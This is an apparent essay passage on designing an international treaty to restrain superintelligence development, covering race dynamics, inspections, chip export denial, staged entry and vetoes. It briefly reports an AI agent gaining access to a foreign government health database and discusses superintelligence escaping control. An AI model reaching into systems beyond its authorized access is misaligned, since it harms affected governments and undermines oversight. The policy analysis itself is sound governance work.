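But the argument from shared danger doesn't remove the fear that the rival will build anyway. If *p* is 20% and the rival builds, a government that holds back loses 28 points on average. It would lose less by racing, unless racing raised the danger above 28%. Two frightened governments could therefore race toward something neither wants. A treaty could prevent this only if each could check on the other, so the shared danger makes inspections more important.

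The argument also holds only if both governments believe the danger is high. A leader who thought *p* was 2% would expect to gain 7.8 points by building alone. Trump's General Assembly speech suggests an estimate closer to 2% than to 20%, while the Qiushi essay suggests at least some influential people in China take the danger more seriously. The numbers in the example are invented, and a government that counted the disaster as a loss of 1,000 points would hold back at a risk of just 1%.

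A scientific committee could matter a great deal here if both governments trusted it. It would have to persuade them that the danger was too great for building the AI to make sense, though it could do so without giving an exact probability. That would still be difficult, given that the UN panel considered the evidence too weak for any estimate.

Actual incidents may be more persuasive than forecasts. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation reported. The incident showed that one country's AI can cause trouble in another, which gave governments a good reason to share incident reports. But it was far from proof that superintelligence would escape everyone's control.

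### Shared benefits

Governments that doubt the danger may still join a treaty if it offers them something. President Emmanuel Macron of France wants countries to pool money and computing power to build advanced open-source models, so that they depend on neither the United States nor China. A treaty could offer members access to a similar project in exchange for accepting inspections.

This would appeal most to countries that can't afford their own models, and least to the two countries whose restraint matters most. It could also spread the danger. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

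The scientific committee would have to decide which models were safe to share, and every government waiting for a model would want it declared safe. Separate experts should therefore distribute the benefits, so that the committee's popularity with member governments doesn't depend on its safety ratings.

### Denying chips to outsiders

Members could also refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries outside the treaty, which gave them a strong reason to join. The restriction worked because the members included nearly all the major producers.

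The members of an AI treaty could make the same threat only if the United States, home of the leading chip designer, joined them. If it stayed out, it could deny them chips instead. The United States has bargained even over its restrictions on China. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. China is also developing its own chips, so each year it will have less to fear from being denied foreign ones.

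If a finding of noncompliance automatically cut off a country's chip supply, the scientific committee would control access to a market worth many billions of dollars. Governments would take its findings seriously, but they would also fight harder over its membership. If exporting countries decided whom to supply, the committee would face less of this pressure, but those countries could ignore its findings.

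### Staged entry

States could begin with incident reports and common tests, then add audits, a register of chips and finally limits on training. The first stage needs little trust, and the United States and China have already agreed to part of it. At each stage, scientists could show that their methods work before a ban depended on them.

Governments might stop at the first stage. The treaty could require them to move to the next stage when a model reached a certain capability, but the committee would then have to announce a result that triggered expensive obligations. Fixed dates would put less pressure on the committee, but they might come too late if AI advanced quickly.

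Negotiators also have to decide how many countries must join before a treaty takes effect. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed members that produced 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to join, the protocol couldn't reach that threshold without Russia, which used the opportunity to win European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

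A similar rule based on computing power could let the United States block the treaty by staying out. All other countries together have about 25% of the leading capacity, so they couldn't meet any requirement above that level. A lower requirement would let them begin without the United States. They could then test inspection methods on one another's data centers, but they couldn't stop the country most likely to build superintelligence.

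### Special seats and vetoes

Major powers will probably demand guaranteed seats and may demand a veto. A guaranteed seat does the scientific committee little harm, because a government that has one can still be outvoted. How much harm a veto does depends on what it covers.

If a country can veto appointments, the committee may lose its most independent experts. If it can veto access to data centers, the committee will lack the evidence to reach a conclusion, and if it can veto publication, nobody outside the committee will know its conclusion. A veto over new limits or penalties is less harmful, because other countries can still read the committee's findings and decide how to respond.

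Negotiators should therefore offer the United States and China a veto over limits and penalties, as the coalition draft does, but insist that the committee be allowed to see the evidence and publish its conclusions. Both countries might still refuse. The United States voted against the UN panel even though the panel can only publish reports.

A joint commission of American and Chinese scientists might be easier for Washington to accept than a UN body. Rival governments have tried this before. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to study how to detect secret nuclear tests. Within two months they agreed that a worldwide network of about 170 land stations and some ships could detect such tests.

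The experts' agreement helped start negotiations on a test ban. A few months later, however, new American data suggested that underground explosions would be harder to detect than the experts had thought, and the Soviet Union refused to reopen the experts' conclusions. The governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow, so their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. An AI commission would face new data far more often, so both governments should agree on rules for revising its findings before it publishes any.
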